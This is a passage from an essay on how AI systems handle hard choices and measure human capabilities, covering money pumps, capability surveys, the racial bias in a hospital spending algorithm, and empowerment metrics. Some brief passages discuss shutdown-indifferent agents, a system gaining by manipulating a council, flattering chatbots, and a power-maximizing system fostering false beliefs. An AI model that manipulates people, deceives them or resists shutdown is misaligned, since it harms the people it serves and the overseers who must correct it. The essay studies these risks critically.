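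In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) draws the stronger conclusion that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. His example is a hiring algorithm that should be fair to men and women. Fairness could require that a given score mean the same chance of being a good candidate for both sexes, that successful men and women have the same average score, or that unsuccessful men and women do. In general no algorithm can meet all three conditions, so Goodman says the definitions of fairness are on a par and an organization has to commit to one. He suspects that much research on fair algorithms has had little effect because organizations are reluctant to commit.

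Wang agrees that present systems can't recognize hard choices but criticizes this use of Chang's theory on four grounds.

1. Neither Chang nor Goodman specifies clearly which AI systems they mean, and neither deals with advanced chatbots. (Goodman wrote before ChatGPT.)
2. Neither explains why a machine that chooses for us has to find the same choices hard.
3. Chang defines hard choices by the reasons a person responds to, and AI systems don't respond to reasons.
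4. Neither offers a constructive proposal.

The fourth criticism now looks too harsh. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, Chang's team is building a prototype app that identifies whether a user faces a hard choice, explains the values at stake, and then asks the user for possible commitments.

Goodman's example also has a gap. The fairness conditions conflict, so every algorithm gives something up, but a trade-off doesn't show that the options are on a par. Giving up a piece of cake to prevent the Holocaust is also a trade-off, and those options aren't on a par. His argument about objective functions is better, since one number can't represent parity, but it doesn't rule out a system that uses several sets of weights and reports when these rank the options differently.

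Chang's rule about when a coin toss is permissible would be hard to apply to such a system, because the ensemble gives the same signal for parity, incomparability and vague weights, and she permits a toss in only two of these cases. Wang sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, but for a town it may be safer to consider how much is at stake and toss a coin only when nobody would mind losing.

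### The money pump

Allowing any maximal option exposes a system to a problem that philosophers and economists call the money pump. Let A− be policy A with one point less health, so it scores 69, 60 and 45.

1. The town has policy A, and someone proposes replacing it with D. Neither is better, so the rule allows the change.
2. Someone then proposes replacing D with A−. The residents can't rank D and A− either, so the rule allows this change too.
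3. The town now has A−, although A dominates it and the town could have kept A.

Every change of policy uses up some money and staff time, so if the town leaves A and later returns to it, the new version of A may well be worse than the original, even if nobody is cheating the town.

The loss can grow over repeated rounds. Suppose the town permits any weight on voice between 0.45 and 0.55 and keeps the other two weights equal. If only A gets worse, the pump stops after five rounds, because A's health has fallen to 64 and D scores higher than A at both extreme weights. If D also loses a point each round, the two policies stay unrankable and the pump can run until D reaches the minimum of 40 for health. A system that maximizes one fixed score can't be pumped this way, because A− always scores less than A.

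A consistent ranking doesn't prevent this. The economist Kotaro Suzumura proposed a consistency condition that *The importance of incompleteness* describes as weaker than a transitive ordering. It forbids any chain in which each option is at least as good as the next and the last is better than the first. The town's ranking meets this condition because D is not at least as good as A, so the rule for choosing is what needs repair.

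One reply is that the rule permits the second change but doesn't require it, so a sensible town would decline. But a designer needs to know what the system will do. If it picks between maximal options at random, it will make both changes in a quarter of the rounds.

A better reply is to have the system remember the options it has turned down and never choose anything worse than one of them. The town gave up A for D, so the system rejects A−. It can still go back to A if A is available, or accept an improved version of it. This rule stops the pump and leaves the ranking as incomplete as before.

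Critics object that the system's choices now depend on its history. A neighbouring town that has always had D is allowed to accept A−, while this town is not, although both face the same two options. A defender can reply that the towns differ, because only one of them could have had A. Sen (1997) likewise allows preferences to depend on the process of choice as well as on its outcomes. The larger difficulty is practical, because the system must record what it turned down and judge whether that option would still be worth as much today. A policy the town rejected ten years ago may have become impossible, or much worse.

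Remembering past choices also fills gaps in the ranking over time. Once the town has turned A down for D, the system treats D as preferable to anything slightly worse than A, and after many such choices few pairs may remain unranked. The town would have no reason to object if it had deliberately committed itself to D, as Chang recommends. But if the system had picked D by tossing a coin, the result would also have decided later questions that nobody knew were connected to it.

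A system that can foresee the offers may not need memory, because it can compare whole plans from the start and reject "move to D, then to A−" because "keep A" is better. This method fails when offers arrive unexpectedly, as most political proposals do.

### Gaps that make an agent easier to stop

Some researchers want AI agents to have incomplete preferences for safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner or later, but still prefer better results among outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such an agent should not give anything up to keep itself running. He and his colleagues trained simple agents this way in small simulated worlds. They used an ordinary numerical reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing the same length, so the agent learns to vary its choice.

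The town could leave a similar gap in its system's ranking, so that the system has no preference between A and D. It would then gain nothing by swaying the council toward either one. If its score put A five points ahead of D, it would gain by persuading the council to choose A, perhaps by describing D's clinics in gloomy terms. Evidence from small simulated worlds gives only modest support for this approach, though, because a system that plans a town's budget would need many such gaps and would have to keep them through further training.

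### Who should choose, and how often to ask

Wang takes an example from research by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who study how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Letting an organ travel further gives sicker patients in other regions a better chance, but long transport costs more and can damage the organ. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation rules on past data. One rule ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance. For each rule, they recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, the distance organs travelled and how sick the recipients were. They identified the rules that others dominate and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

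People therefore make the hard choice once, when they adopt a rule, and a computer uses that rule to rank the patients for each liver. They choose between outcomes they can understand, such as numbers of deaths, instead of setting weights in the abstract. But the rule is itself a score, so it will rank every pair of patients, including pairs a doctor would find impossible to rank.

The alternative is for the system to ask people about each hard case. The number of questions then depends on how the system decides which cases are hard. The table uses the HDI results to show how many questions people would have to answer each day if the system made 1,000 comparisons a day.

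| If the comparisons resemble those among | Questions if it asks unless one option dominates | Questions if it asks only when robustness is below 25% |
|---|---|---|
| All 177 countries | 303 | about 80 |
| The top ten countries | 911 | 556 |

At five minutes each, 80 questions take nearly seven hours and 911 take about 76 hours. People who answer that many are likely to start approving whatever comes first. A designer can reduce the number of questions by narrowing the range of weights, but then the system will settle more cases using weights more precise than anyone has justified.

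Some systems can't refer hard choices to people. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed each one to its passenger would be dangerous and pointless, and suggests that recognizing hard choices matters most where decisions are infrequent and there is time to think. Even then, the town needs a default while it waits for an answer, or, like Buridan's ass, it will fail to act because no option ranks above the others. Keeping the current policy is the natural default, unless that policy leaves someone below a minimum.

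Sometimes nobody has to choose for everyone. If the town can afford either a clinic or evening classes in each district, each district can decide which it wants. If the town can give each resident a voucher for one or the other, residents can decide individually. Offering people the choice leaves them with larger capability sets than choosing for them would, and the system never has to rank the two options.

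A and D are policies for the whole town, so someone has to choose between them. Sen (1997) notes that who makes a choice can matter as well as what they choose, and here it affects one of the goods at stake, political voice. D scores 60 for it, but if the system adopts D by itself, the residents have no say in the decision that strengthens their voice.

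## Can a system tell what people are able to do from what they do?

Policy D's score of 60 for political voice has to come from some kind of data, and election turnout is the easiest to collect. But the town wants to know who was able to vote, and turnout shows only who did.

A resident who votes has shown that she was able to. If she doesn't vote, she may have had no way to reach the polling station or may have preferred to do something else, and the voting record is the same in both cases. Voting also doesn't show that she could have stayed at home, since her employer may check that his staff have voted.

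Turnout is the product of two shares:

turnout = share of residents able to vote × share of those who choose to

A turnout of 35% could come from a town where everyone can vote and 35% choose to, or from one where only half can and 70% of them do. The share of residents able to vote could therefore be anything from 35% to 100%.

Nussbaum herself infers what people are able to do from what they do. She credits Gujarat with extending political capabilities to everyone because its rate of political participation is high, then points out that she has inferred the capability from the functioning and that "it seems hard to do otherwise empirically". Everyone who participates is able to, so high participation makes the inference fairly safe for the state as a whole. It is less safe for each person, because anyone who is shut out of politics will be among the minority who didn't take part.

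The economist Paul Anand (not Sudhir Anand, who criticized the HDI) has spent years looking for better evidence of what people are able to do. In *The measurement of capabilities*, Anand, Santos and Smith (2008) accept that nobody can list everything in a person's capability set. They argue that most welfare statistics are only indicators, and that the proper question is whether a survey can indicate how large the set is. Some survey questions ask directly about opportunities, abilities or constraints, such as whether someone has the use of a car or whether anything prevents her from moving house. Others ask what she does and why. A few record things that almost nobody would choose, such as being assaulted, which the researchers treat as evidence of a smaller capability set.

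### Asking people what they are able to do

Direct questions can pick up losses of capability that records of behaviour miss. Anand and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 adults in Britain in 2005, using more than 60 indicators. Women reported much more fear than men of walking near home at night. A woman who stays in because she is afraid adds nothing to the crime figures, so a system that relied on those figures would count her street as safe. But the answers are partly subjective. Anand and colleagues say that how safe someone feels depends on the actual danger, their attitude to risk and whether they go out at all.

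*The Development of Capability Indicators* (Anand, Hunter and colleagues, 2009) presents a survey based on a much-discussed account of the capabilities that make up a good life. Health economists wanted something shorter, and the best-developed of the shorter questionnaires are the ICECAP family. ICECAP-A, the version for adults, has one question on each of five areas: stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Respondents pick one of four levels for each area. For achievement, these range from "I can achieve and progress in all aspects of my life" to being unable to do so in any aspect.

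*Can capabilities be self-reported?* (Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues, 2013) tested whether people understand such questions by having 34 people in the UK think aloud while they filled in ICECAP-A. Of the 170 answers, 3.5% contained an error, and in another 5.9% the person struggled but answered without error. A standard health questionnaire, EQ-5D, produced more errors (5.9%) but fewer struggles (1.5%). Several participants clearly distinguished what they could have from what they had. One woman said that she could have a lot of love and friendship but was "a bit picky and choosy". Others took "can" to refer to their potential or their aspirations. One man didn't understand why the question about love and support used the word, so he reported how much of both he actually had. The data therefore record his answer as a capability, although it describes his functioning.

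The most direct test is to ask people both what they are able to do and what they actually do. Al‐Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, changed the ICECAP-A questionnaire to ask the two questions side by side, and 943 respondents gave 4,637 pairs of answers.

- In 86% of the pairs, capability and functioning were at the same level.
- In 12%, capability was higher, nearly always by one level.
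- In 2%, functioning was higher, which is logically impossible.

Among the 895 people who answered every question, 34% reported more capability than functioning in at least one area. This gap was most common for achievement (17%) and least common for attachment (8%). It was more common among people with degrees and people in poor health. Capability varied more with education and functioning varied more with health, so a government that switched between these measures might spend money on different people.

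The sample was not representative, as it was made up of relatives of people who had had meningitis, three-quarters of them women and 45% with a degree. A more serious problem is that the 86% has two possible explanations. Most people may do about as much as they can, or they may work out what they can do from what they do, as the man did with the question about love and support. In the second case, the survey has only replaced the researcher's inference with the respondent's.

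Most other validation results don't settle this. Researchers usually check construct validity by testing what *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression* calls "mini-theories" about how capability should relate to other things, for example that severely depressed people will report less of it. Proud, McLoughlin and Kinghorn (2019), in *ICECAP-O, the current state of play*, reviewed 24 studies of the version for older people and found that it does well on such checks, with some problems in the content of the questions. Another systematic review, *Measuring capabilities in health and physical activity promotion*, reports good results for both versions, including agreement with EQ-5D. But EQ-5D measures functioning, so a questionnaire that captured only functioning would pass the same test, perhaps more easily.

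Answers also have to be stable. In *Test–retest reliability of capability measurement in the UK general population*, Al-Janabi, Flynn and colleagues (2014) gave people the ICECAP-A questionnaire twice, two weeks apart. The answers were moderately consistent, somewhat less so than self-reported health, and they suggest this may be because some of the questions are more social. That consistency is adequate for comparing large groups, but it is a weak basis for a rule that depends on whether one resident is just above or just below a minimum.

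### Reasons, refusals and shared aims

A researcher can record what people do and ask them why, but their answers don't always show what they are able to do, because people can lose interest in things they were never able to do. If a resident says she didn't vote because she was working, that suggests an obstacle. If she says she wasn't interested, the researcher will probably count her as able to vote, even if she lost interest because she was never able to.

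Evidence that someone turned an option down is stronger than evidence that she simply didn't take it, because it shows that she had the option. A resident who refuses a free lift to the polling station could have voted. This only works if the offer was real. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, describes job platforms that send applicants timed tests, and imagines an algorithm that shares the tests out fairly between groups. A blind applicant may receive a test that doesn't work with her screen reader, the software that turns a web page into speech or braille. The platform's log would show that she got the test and didn't complete it, as it would for a sighted applicant who lost interest. Anyone can count how many tests each group received, which is an advantage for public accountability. Lundgard is less sure that capability measures can be checked so easily.

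Another approach compares groups that are assumed to want the same things, which avoids having to survey them. Suppose everyone in one district can vote and turnout is 70%, while turnout in a second district is 35%. If people in both districts are equally keen to vote, then only 35/70, or half, of the second district's residents can. But if only 50% of the second district's residents would vote given the chance, the share who can is 35/50, or 70%. The estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what people want, which can't be checked from turnout alone.

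The assumption is safest for things that nearly everyone wants to avoid. In the survey by Anand and colleagues, 15% of women and 5% of men reported having experienced sexual assault, and we can treat that as a loss of capability without studying their preferences. The assumption is much weaker for voting, and weaker still for play or religion, where people reasonably want different things.

### Capability as a hidden variable

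Statisticians often infer a cause they can't observe from effects they can, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms. Anand and colleagues did this with latent class analysis, which sorts people into unobserved groups that explain as much as possible of the pattern in their answers. They tried models with five to nine groups and found that six best balanced fit and simplicity.

One group, about 8% of the sample, scored worst or close to worst on nearly every indicator. Just over half its members had limited health, compared with 14% to 39% in the other groups. It also had the lowest incomes and, surprisingly, the youngest average age. This is useful to a government because it suggests some people are short of capabilities in every area, which separate averages for health, schooling and voice would not reveal.

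However, the model finds whatever accounts for the correlations among the answers, and Anand and colleagues interpret it as capability. All five personality traits they measured helped predict which group a person was in. The researchers can't tell whether personality changes people's opportunities or only how people cope and answer questions. A larger survey of the same kind wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict the same answers.

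### When people stop wanting what they can't have

Sen's contented slave is the extreme case of adaptation, in which people adjust their wants, or their reports, to what is available. Sen worries that people who expect little will under-report their problems in surveys. In their think-aloud study, Al-Janabi and colleagues connect this to response shift, an idea from quality-of-life research. A serious illness can change the standard by which a patient judges her life, so she may give the same answer as before although she can do much less.

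Adaptation affects each method differently. It most directly distorts the reasons people give, since an adapted person would say "I'm not interested." It can raise the score on a capability questionnaire, because someone who expects little can more easily report "a lot of enjoyment." It can also lower the score if people no longer notice options they have. And a district that got its first polling station last year may still have low turnout out of habit, in which case comparing it with other districts would wrongly suggest that its residents can't vote.

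Not all adaptation is a problem. One pensioner in the think-aloud study found the question about achievement awkward because they had little chance of taking a degree at their age. That view might be sensible after a life well spent, or it might come from never having heard of a university that takes older students. Anand and colleagues say that many people would recognize some adaptations as healthy, but that nobody has an account of what role adaptation should play.

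One way to reduce this problem is to ask about people's options separately from their feelings about them. *Measurement invariance and adapted preferences* examines ICECAP-A alongside a newer questionnaire, WeRFree, which has five questions on "perceived access to options" and ten on how people judge and feel about their lives. Because the first five measure perceived access, they miss options that people don't know about. Facts from outside the survey can help. If a resident says she can easily attend council meetings but the last bus leaves before they start, the town has a reason to check her answer.

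Anand and colleagues found that 17 of their indicators were significantly related to how satisfied people were with their lives. Keeping only those indicators would be the wrong way to fix the problem, because a town that dropped the others would be treating a missing capability as harmless whenever people had got used to living without it.

### The algorithm that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers have used commercial software to decide which patients get into "high-risk care management" programs, which offer dedicated nurses and additional appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind are applied to about 200 million people a year. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan examined a leading example in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019). They had access to the software's inputs,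 its scores and what happened to the patients afterwards, data that outside researchers rarely get.

The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care in the following year. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile qualified for the program automatically. For those above the 55th percentile, the software prompted a doctor to consider enrolling them.

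The score predicted spending well but was a poor measure of need. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney problems than White patients with the same score. When a simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed, the Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

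The explanation is that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All these patients had insurance, but insurance is only one of the things a person needs to get care. Obermeyer and colleagues list transport, demands from jobs and children, discrimination and well-founded distrust of doctors among the likely causes. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. In the capability approach, the care people received is a functioning, and spending is a record of it. The software's makers used spending as a proxy for need, so patients who had trouble getting care looked like patients who needed little.

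To see how much the choice of target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors with the same method and data but a different target for each. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each predictor.

| What the software predicts | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
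| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The three differ only modestly as predictors, yet the Black share of the group nearly doubles. Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

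This error did not depend on how strongly the software optimized. Indicators can also fail because a system optimizes them, but nobody here had gamed the spending figures or changed their behaviour to influence a score. A clerk who ranked patients by their true future costs would have produced the same kind of bias. More accurate predictions of spending wouldn't have helped either, because they would have reproduced the difference in access more accurately.

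Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on its own data for 3,695,943 patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then began an unpaid collaboration with the maker to put better health measures into a future version. The paper appeared while that work was under way, so it reports a successful trial but doesn't show that hospitals received a corrected product.

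The new target is an imperfect measure of need because it counts only diagnosed chronic illnesses, and people who have trouble seeing a doctor will have more undiagnosed ones. The figure of 7,758 therefore probably understates the remaining bias somewhat.

The case soon became a reference point for work on fair algorithms. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint it in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for data science students, next to a 2020 comment from *Nature* by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus. Kusner and Loftus observe that treatment people can't get is, by definition, cheaper. They want developers to build causal models, which set out what influences what, including unmeasured factors such as access to care. They also warn that many causal models can produce the same data, so a developer usually can't find the right one without experiments and expert knowledge.

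### Assistants with long memories

A language-model assistant that kept years of someone's messages would have far richer data than turnout or medical bills. The messages might show that she looked up buses to a council meeting, found that the last one left at eight, and decided not to go. They would then record an attempt, an obstacle and a reason for giving up, without a researcher having to run a survey.

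But the record still consists of things she did, including what she chose to mention. Someone who ruled out politics years ago never looks up the bus to a council meeting, so the assistant has the least information about people whose options have been narrow the longest. A woman who hasn't mentioned council meetings in ten years may find them dull, or she may never have been able to get to one. Kusner and Loftus's warning applies here, since more data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. In 2025, Wang and the *Full-Stack Alignment* paper both pointed out a similar ambiguity in records of people's choices.

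The assistant can also change the behaviour it records. In the experiment that Ruan and colleagues described, the more flattering chatbots drew people back for more conversations. A system that took those extra conversations as evidence that its users preferred chatting with it to human company would be partly measuring its own influence.

Unlike a log, an assistant can ask questions or offer help. It could offer to arrange a lift to the meeting. If she goes, the missing bus was probably the obstacle, and if she turns down a lift that would have worked, she had the option and didn't want it. This is a small experiment of the kind Kusner and Loftus recommend, and she should know about it and agree to it. Asking her whether she could go would have the same problems as the questionnaires.

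Anyone who tests such an assistant should compare it with a program that assumes people can do exactly what they do, and no more. That program would match 86% of the answers in Al‐Janabi's survey, but it would be wrong about at least one of the five areas for 39% of the people who answered everything. An assistant with 86% accuracy might therefore have learned nothing about capability, so a useful test would score it separately on the one answer in seven where capability and functioning differ.

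## Can the range of a person's options be scored directly?

Turnout doesn't show who was able to vote, and a designer may not want to decide how much voting is worth. The designer might instead try to score the capability set itself, which seems to need neither indicators nor weights. If a resident could live in sixteen ways and a new policy leaves her fifteen, she has lost something, whatever she would have chosen and however anyone rates the options.

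### Counting options

The best-known attempt comes from Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They rank menus, sets of options from which a person picks one, by how much freedom each menu offers. They begin with three conditions:

1. All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of those two.
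3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they compare.

Together with transitivity, these conditions allow only one ranking, by number of options. A menu of voting and reading therefore ranks equal to a menu of humming and whistling, since each has two options.

1. Voting alone ties with humming alone. Add reading to both, and voting and reading tie with humming and reading.
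2. Reading alone ties with whistling alone. Add humming to both, and humming and reading tie with humming and whistling.
3. So voting and reading tie with humming and whistling. By the same steps, any two menus of two options tie.
4. Humming and whistling beat humming alone. Add yawning to both, and humming, whistling and yawning beat humming and yawning, which tie with voting and reading.

By this count, someone who can hum, whistle or yawn has more freedom than someone who can vote or read. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle", and anyone who rejects the result must reject at least one of the conditions that imply it.

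Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the conditions in turn to find out which one is responsible. If an extra option need not increase freedom but can never reduce it, the only possible rankings are by number of options and one on which all menus tie. If the third condition covers adding options but not removing them, a ranking may also count options only up to some limit, so that a sixth option, for example, adds nothing. All these rankings still treat voting and humming alike. Foster concludes that the first condition is responsible for the result. He finds it reasonable if we know only how many options there are, but hard to defend once we know which ones people prefer.

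Most people seem to judge freedom by counting options. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, asked 4,902 people in ten countries to compare menus of hospitals for two otherwise identical individuals. A large majority ranked the menus' freedom by the number of hospitals. When asked which menu was better overall, respondents used more varied rules, most of them based on the quality of the hospitals. But they also put some value on freedom for its own sake. More than 80% at least once preferred a menu that they thought offered more freedom, even though the best hospital on the other menu was at least as good. Every option was a hospital, so respondents did not have to compare important options with trivial ones, such as voting with yawning.

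### Who decides what an option is worth?

Sen argues, against the counting rule, that the freedom a menu offers depends on the value of its options. Foster describes a way to apply this without assuming that anyone knows exactly what a person wants. We list the preferences she might have. One menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference on the list. A menu of voting and reading offers more freedom than a menu of humming, whistling and yawning if every preference on the list puts voting or reading above all three. If some preferences on the list put voting above reading and others put reading above voting, the menu with only voting and the menu with only reading are unranked, like policies A and D.

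How menus compare depends heavily on how many preferences are on the list. If there is only one, only the best option on each menu counts. If the list includes every logically possible preference, one menu is sure to offer as much freedom as another only if it contains everything on the other. The economist Kenneth Arrow suggested giving each preference a probability and averaging the value of the best option. Foster notes that if all possible preferences are equally likely, this method can reduce to counting options. So a designer who counts options in effect ignores what we know about people and assumes that residents are as likely to prefer yawning to voting as the reverse.

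But someone has to decide which capabilities go on the list. According to *Sugden's Critique of the Capability Approach* (2011), the economist Robert Sugden worries that theorists or society could use Sen's approach to judge what is best for people and then restrict their liberty. The paper argues that this criticism succeeds against a narrow reading of Sen but has less force against a broad one. It also argues that the criticism applies less fully to Nussbaum, because she lets people act on whatever desires they have as long as they don't harm others.

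Scoring options by each person's own preferences would avoid the list, but people who adapt to their limits would then appear to gain freedom. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, gives the example of Bob, who wants to be a doctor more than a farmer. A new government bans medical education, and he comes to prefer farming. If freedom is ranked by whether his favourite option is available, he correctly counts as less free after the ban, but only until he adapts. He then counts as being as free as he was before the ban, because farming was always open to him. Some economists would replace his actual preferences with reasonable ones, but Costella points out that nobody agrees on what counts as reasonable.

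Costella would keep Bob's actual preferences but use them for a different purpose. An option can add to his freedom even if he would never take it, because turning it down lets him express what he cares about. A resident who never votes would still lose something if the town took away her vote. Costella also assumes that an option adds this kind of value only if it differs meaningfully from those already available. That rule would exclude another kind of yawn, but a system applying it would still need a way to tell which differences are meaningful to the person.

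### Empowerment

AI researchers arrived at a similar count through information theory. In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the greatest amount of information that someone's actions can carry about the later state of the world. If a resident used her actions to send messages to an observer who saw only how things turned out, she could send more messages the more distinct outcomes she could bring about.

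As a formula,

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of mixing her actions, of *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

where *A* is her action, *S* is the resulting state, and *H* measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question removes. *H*(*S*) is the observer's uncertainty about the state before learning what she did, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is what remains afterwards. In a deterministic world, her action settles the state, so nothing remains. *H*(*S*) is largest when all the states she can reach are equally likely, and it then equals the logarithm, to base 2, of their number.

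Empowerment is lower when actions have unreliable results. If a person has two actions, and each produces the other's result 10% of the time, her empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1. This is an advantage over a plain count of options, which would treat a bus that often fails to arrive the same as a reliable one, even though it gives her less control.

Now suppose that a resident can reach 16 states in a deterministic world, and that she has voted in only one of them.

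| Change | States she can reach | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 4 |
| She loses the vote | 15 | 3.91 |
| She keeps the vote and gains 16 trivial variants | 32 | 5 |
| She loses the vote and gains 16 trivial variants | 31 | 4.95 |

A system that maximized a person's empowerment would close her polling station if the money saved bought her a choice of 16 new curtain colours at home, because empowerment measures how many different outcomes she can bring about without weighing their importance.

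Even the small drop in score from losing the vote depends on how the designer describes the world. Suppose that each state instead records four independent facts, namely whether she has voted, seen a doctor, visited the library and met a friend. That again makes 16 states and 4 bits. If she can no longer vote, half of the states disappear and she has 3 bits, so the same loss now lowers her score by more than ten times as much. Adding any other independent yes-or-no choice, such as whether to draw the curtains, would bring her back to 4. The designer's decision about what to record as a separate state therefore sets a weight for voting, even though the designer never chose one, just as the ends of a scale set weights in an index that averages its columns.

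### Assistants that widen people's choices

Empowerment appeals to engineers because an assistant can use it to help people without first working out what they want. *AvE* (2020) tested this in several simulations and then in a user study, where people worked with a "copilot" designed to increase their empowerment. It reports that the assistance helped, without any assumptions about what people intended. But it also found that general empowerment was not the best method when an assistant could infer a person's goal accurately. This is to be expected, since an assistant that knows you want to go to the library helps more by taking you there than by keeping other destinations open.

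Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so *AvE* instead simulated random actions many times and measured the variance of the final states, which is how widely they scatter. Variance can rank people's situations differently from empowerment. If a person is equally likely to end up at either of two places 20 steps apart, the variance is 100. If she is equally likely to end up at any of five places in a line, each one step from the next, the variance is only 2, although she has more places to choose from.

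*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) objects that this substitute is hard to use in more complicated settings and doesn't necessarily help people achieve their goals. Its method trains an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on the world. The assistant learns from experience which states she may want to reach, given what she is doing now, and aims to help her reach those states rather than every state.

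This is close to Sen's view that options count by their value, except that the value comes from the person's behaviour. It should give less weight to curtain colours, which few people go out of their way to obtain. But, like the assistant with years of someone's messages, a system using this method would learn little about options the person gave up on long ago.

Helping one person can also reduce someone else's options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulates worlds with a user, an assistant and a bystander, and examines 106 layouts in which an assistant that maximized the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's. When the assistant maximized the sum of the two, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of these layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the user earned less reward and the bystander earned more. Since all 106 layouts were ones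 where the harm had occurred, the results don't show how common it is, but they do show that adding the bystander's empowerment to the score only partly fixes the problem.

A sum also lets one person's gain offset another's loss, as an average across people does. If the user and the bystander can each reach 16 states, their total is 4 + 4 = 8 bits. If the user can reach 64 and the bystander only 4, the total is still 6 + 2 = 8 bits.

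### A score of human power

Heitzig and Potham designed their measure of human power partly to correct such faults. They object that empowerment in Klyubin's sense has no clear interpretation in terms of goals that people can attain. In their formula, a person's power is

*I* = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of *C*<sup>*ζ*</sup>

where *C* is her chance of attaining a goal, discounted for delay, and *ζ* sets how much reliability matters. They suggest *ζ* = 2. Four goals that she can attain with a 50% chance then give her 0 bits, because each contributes only a quarter, whereas four certain goals would give her 2.

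The measure also allows for human error, which limits the gain from adding options. Suppose a resident is about 20 times as likely to pick the option that serves her goal as any other single option. The more options she has, the less often she gets what she wants. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, her power is greatest with 19 options. With 16 she has 2.39 bits of power, and adding 16 trivial options would reduce this to 2.31, so a system that maximized her power would not add them.

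That improves on empowerment, but it still undervalues the vote. If losing the vote cuts her options from 16 to 15, her power falls by only 0.01 bits. The drop is this small because every goal counts equally, as Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom requires. That axiom is related to Pattanaik and Xu's first condition.

The protection for people with little power has the same limit. Heitzig and Potham combine individuals' power as

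*P* = −log₂ of the sum, over all people, of 2<sup>−*ξ* × *I*</sup>

where a larger *ξ* gives more priority to the least powerful. They prove that reducing one person's power from 1 bit to 0 can't be made up by any gains for *k* others who start with 1 bit, as long as *k* is at most 2<sup>*ξ*</sup> − 1. In a town of 10,000 people, this protects everybody's last choice between two options if *ξ* is at least 13.3.

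Suppose *ξ* is 13.3 and all the residents have 16 options and never make mistakes. If one loses the vote and two others each gain 16 new options, all curtain colours, the loss adds about 1.4 times her original term to the sum and the gains remove almost two terms of that size, so *P* rises. A very strong aversion to inequality protects how much choice each person has, but not a particular choice such as the vote.

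Some of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham derive from their score looks desirable. Their system would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order, because the person might have given it by mistake and be unable to reverse its effects. With a 10% error rate and a discount of 1% per step, it would wait until the person had given the order twice. It would also make binding commitments, since people can plan better when they know how it will act. But it might lead people to hold false beliefs about one another if this helped them attain more goals. Someone judging the system by Nussbaum's list would object that the deception damages people's practical reason and relationships, even if it puts more goals within reach.

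These results concern simple models. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) adds a learning experiment in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, and says that tests in large environments with real people are still badly needed. Heitzig and Potham assume that the system already has a model of how the world works and how people with different goals would behave, and they set aside the difficult task of training it. Tests with real people would have to supply that model. The designer of a gridworld knows which squares a person can reach, but the surveys and turnout figures failed to show whether a town resident can get to the polling station.

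### Weights and minimums again

A designer can fix the count by weighting each option, which Foster suggests as a generalization of Pattanaik and Xu's rule. Heitzig and Potham also mention replacing the plain sum over goals with one that reflects beliefs about which goals people have. Either change requires the designer to decide how much voting matters. The vote's weight must also exceed the total weight of everything a system might offer in exchange, as in the formula that gave political voice strict priority. If the system offers 16 curtain colours that count as 1 each, the vote must count as more than 16.

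Grouping near-duplicates would help, so that all the colours together count as one option. Foster mentions a similar proposal to measure how different the options are from one another instead of counting them. But this needs a measure of difference, and under a measure based only on physical actions, voting in a council election is very similar to voting in a television contest.

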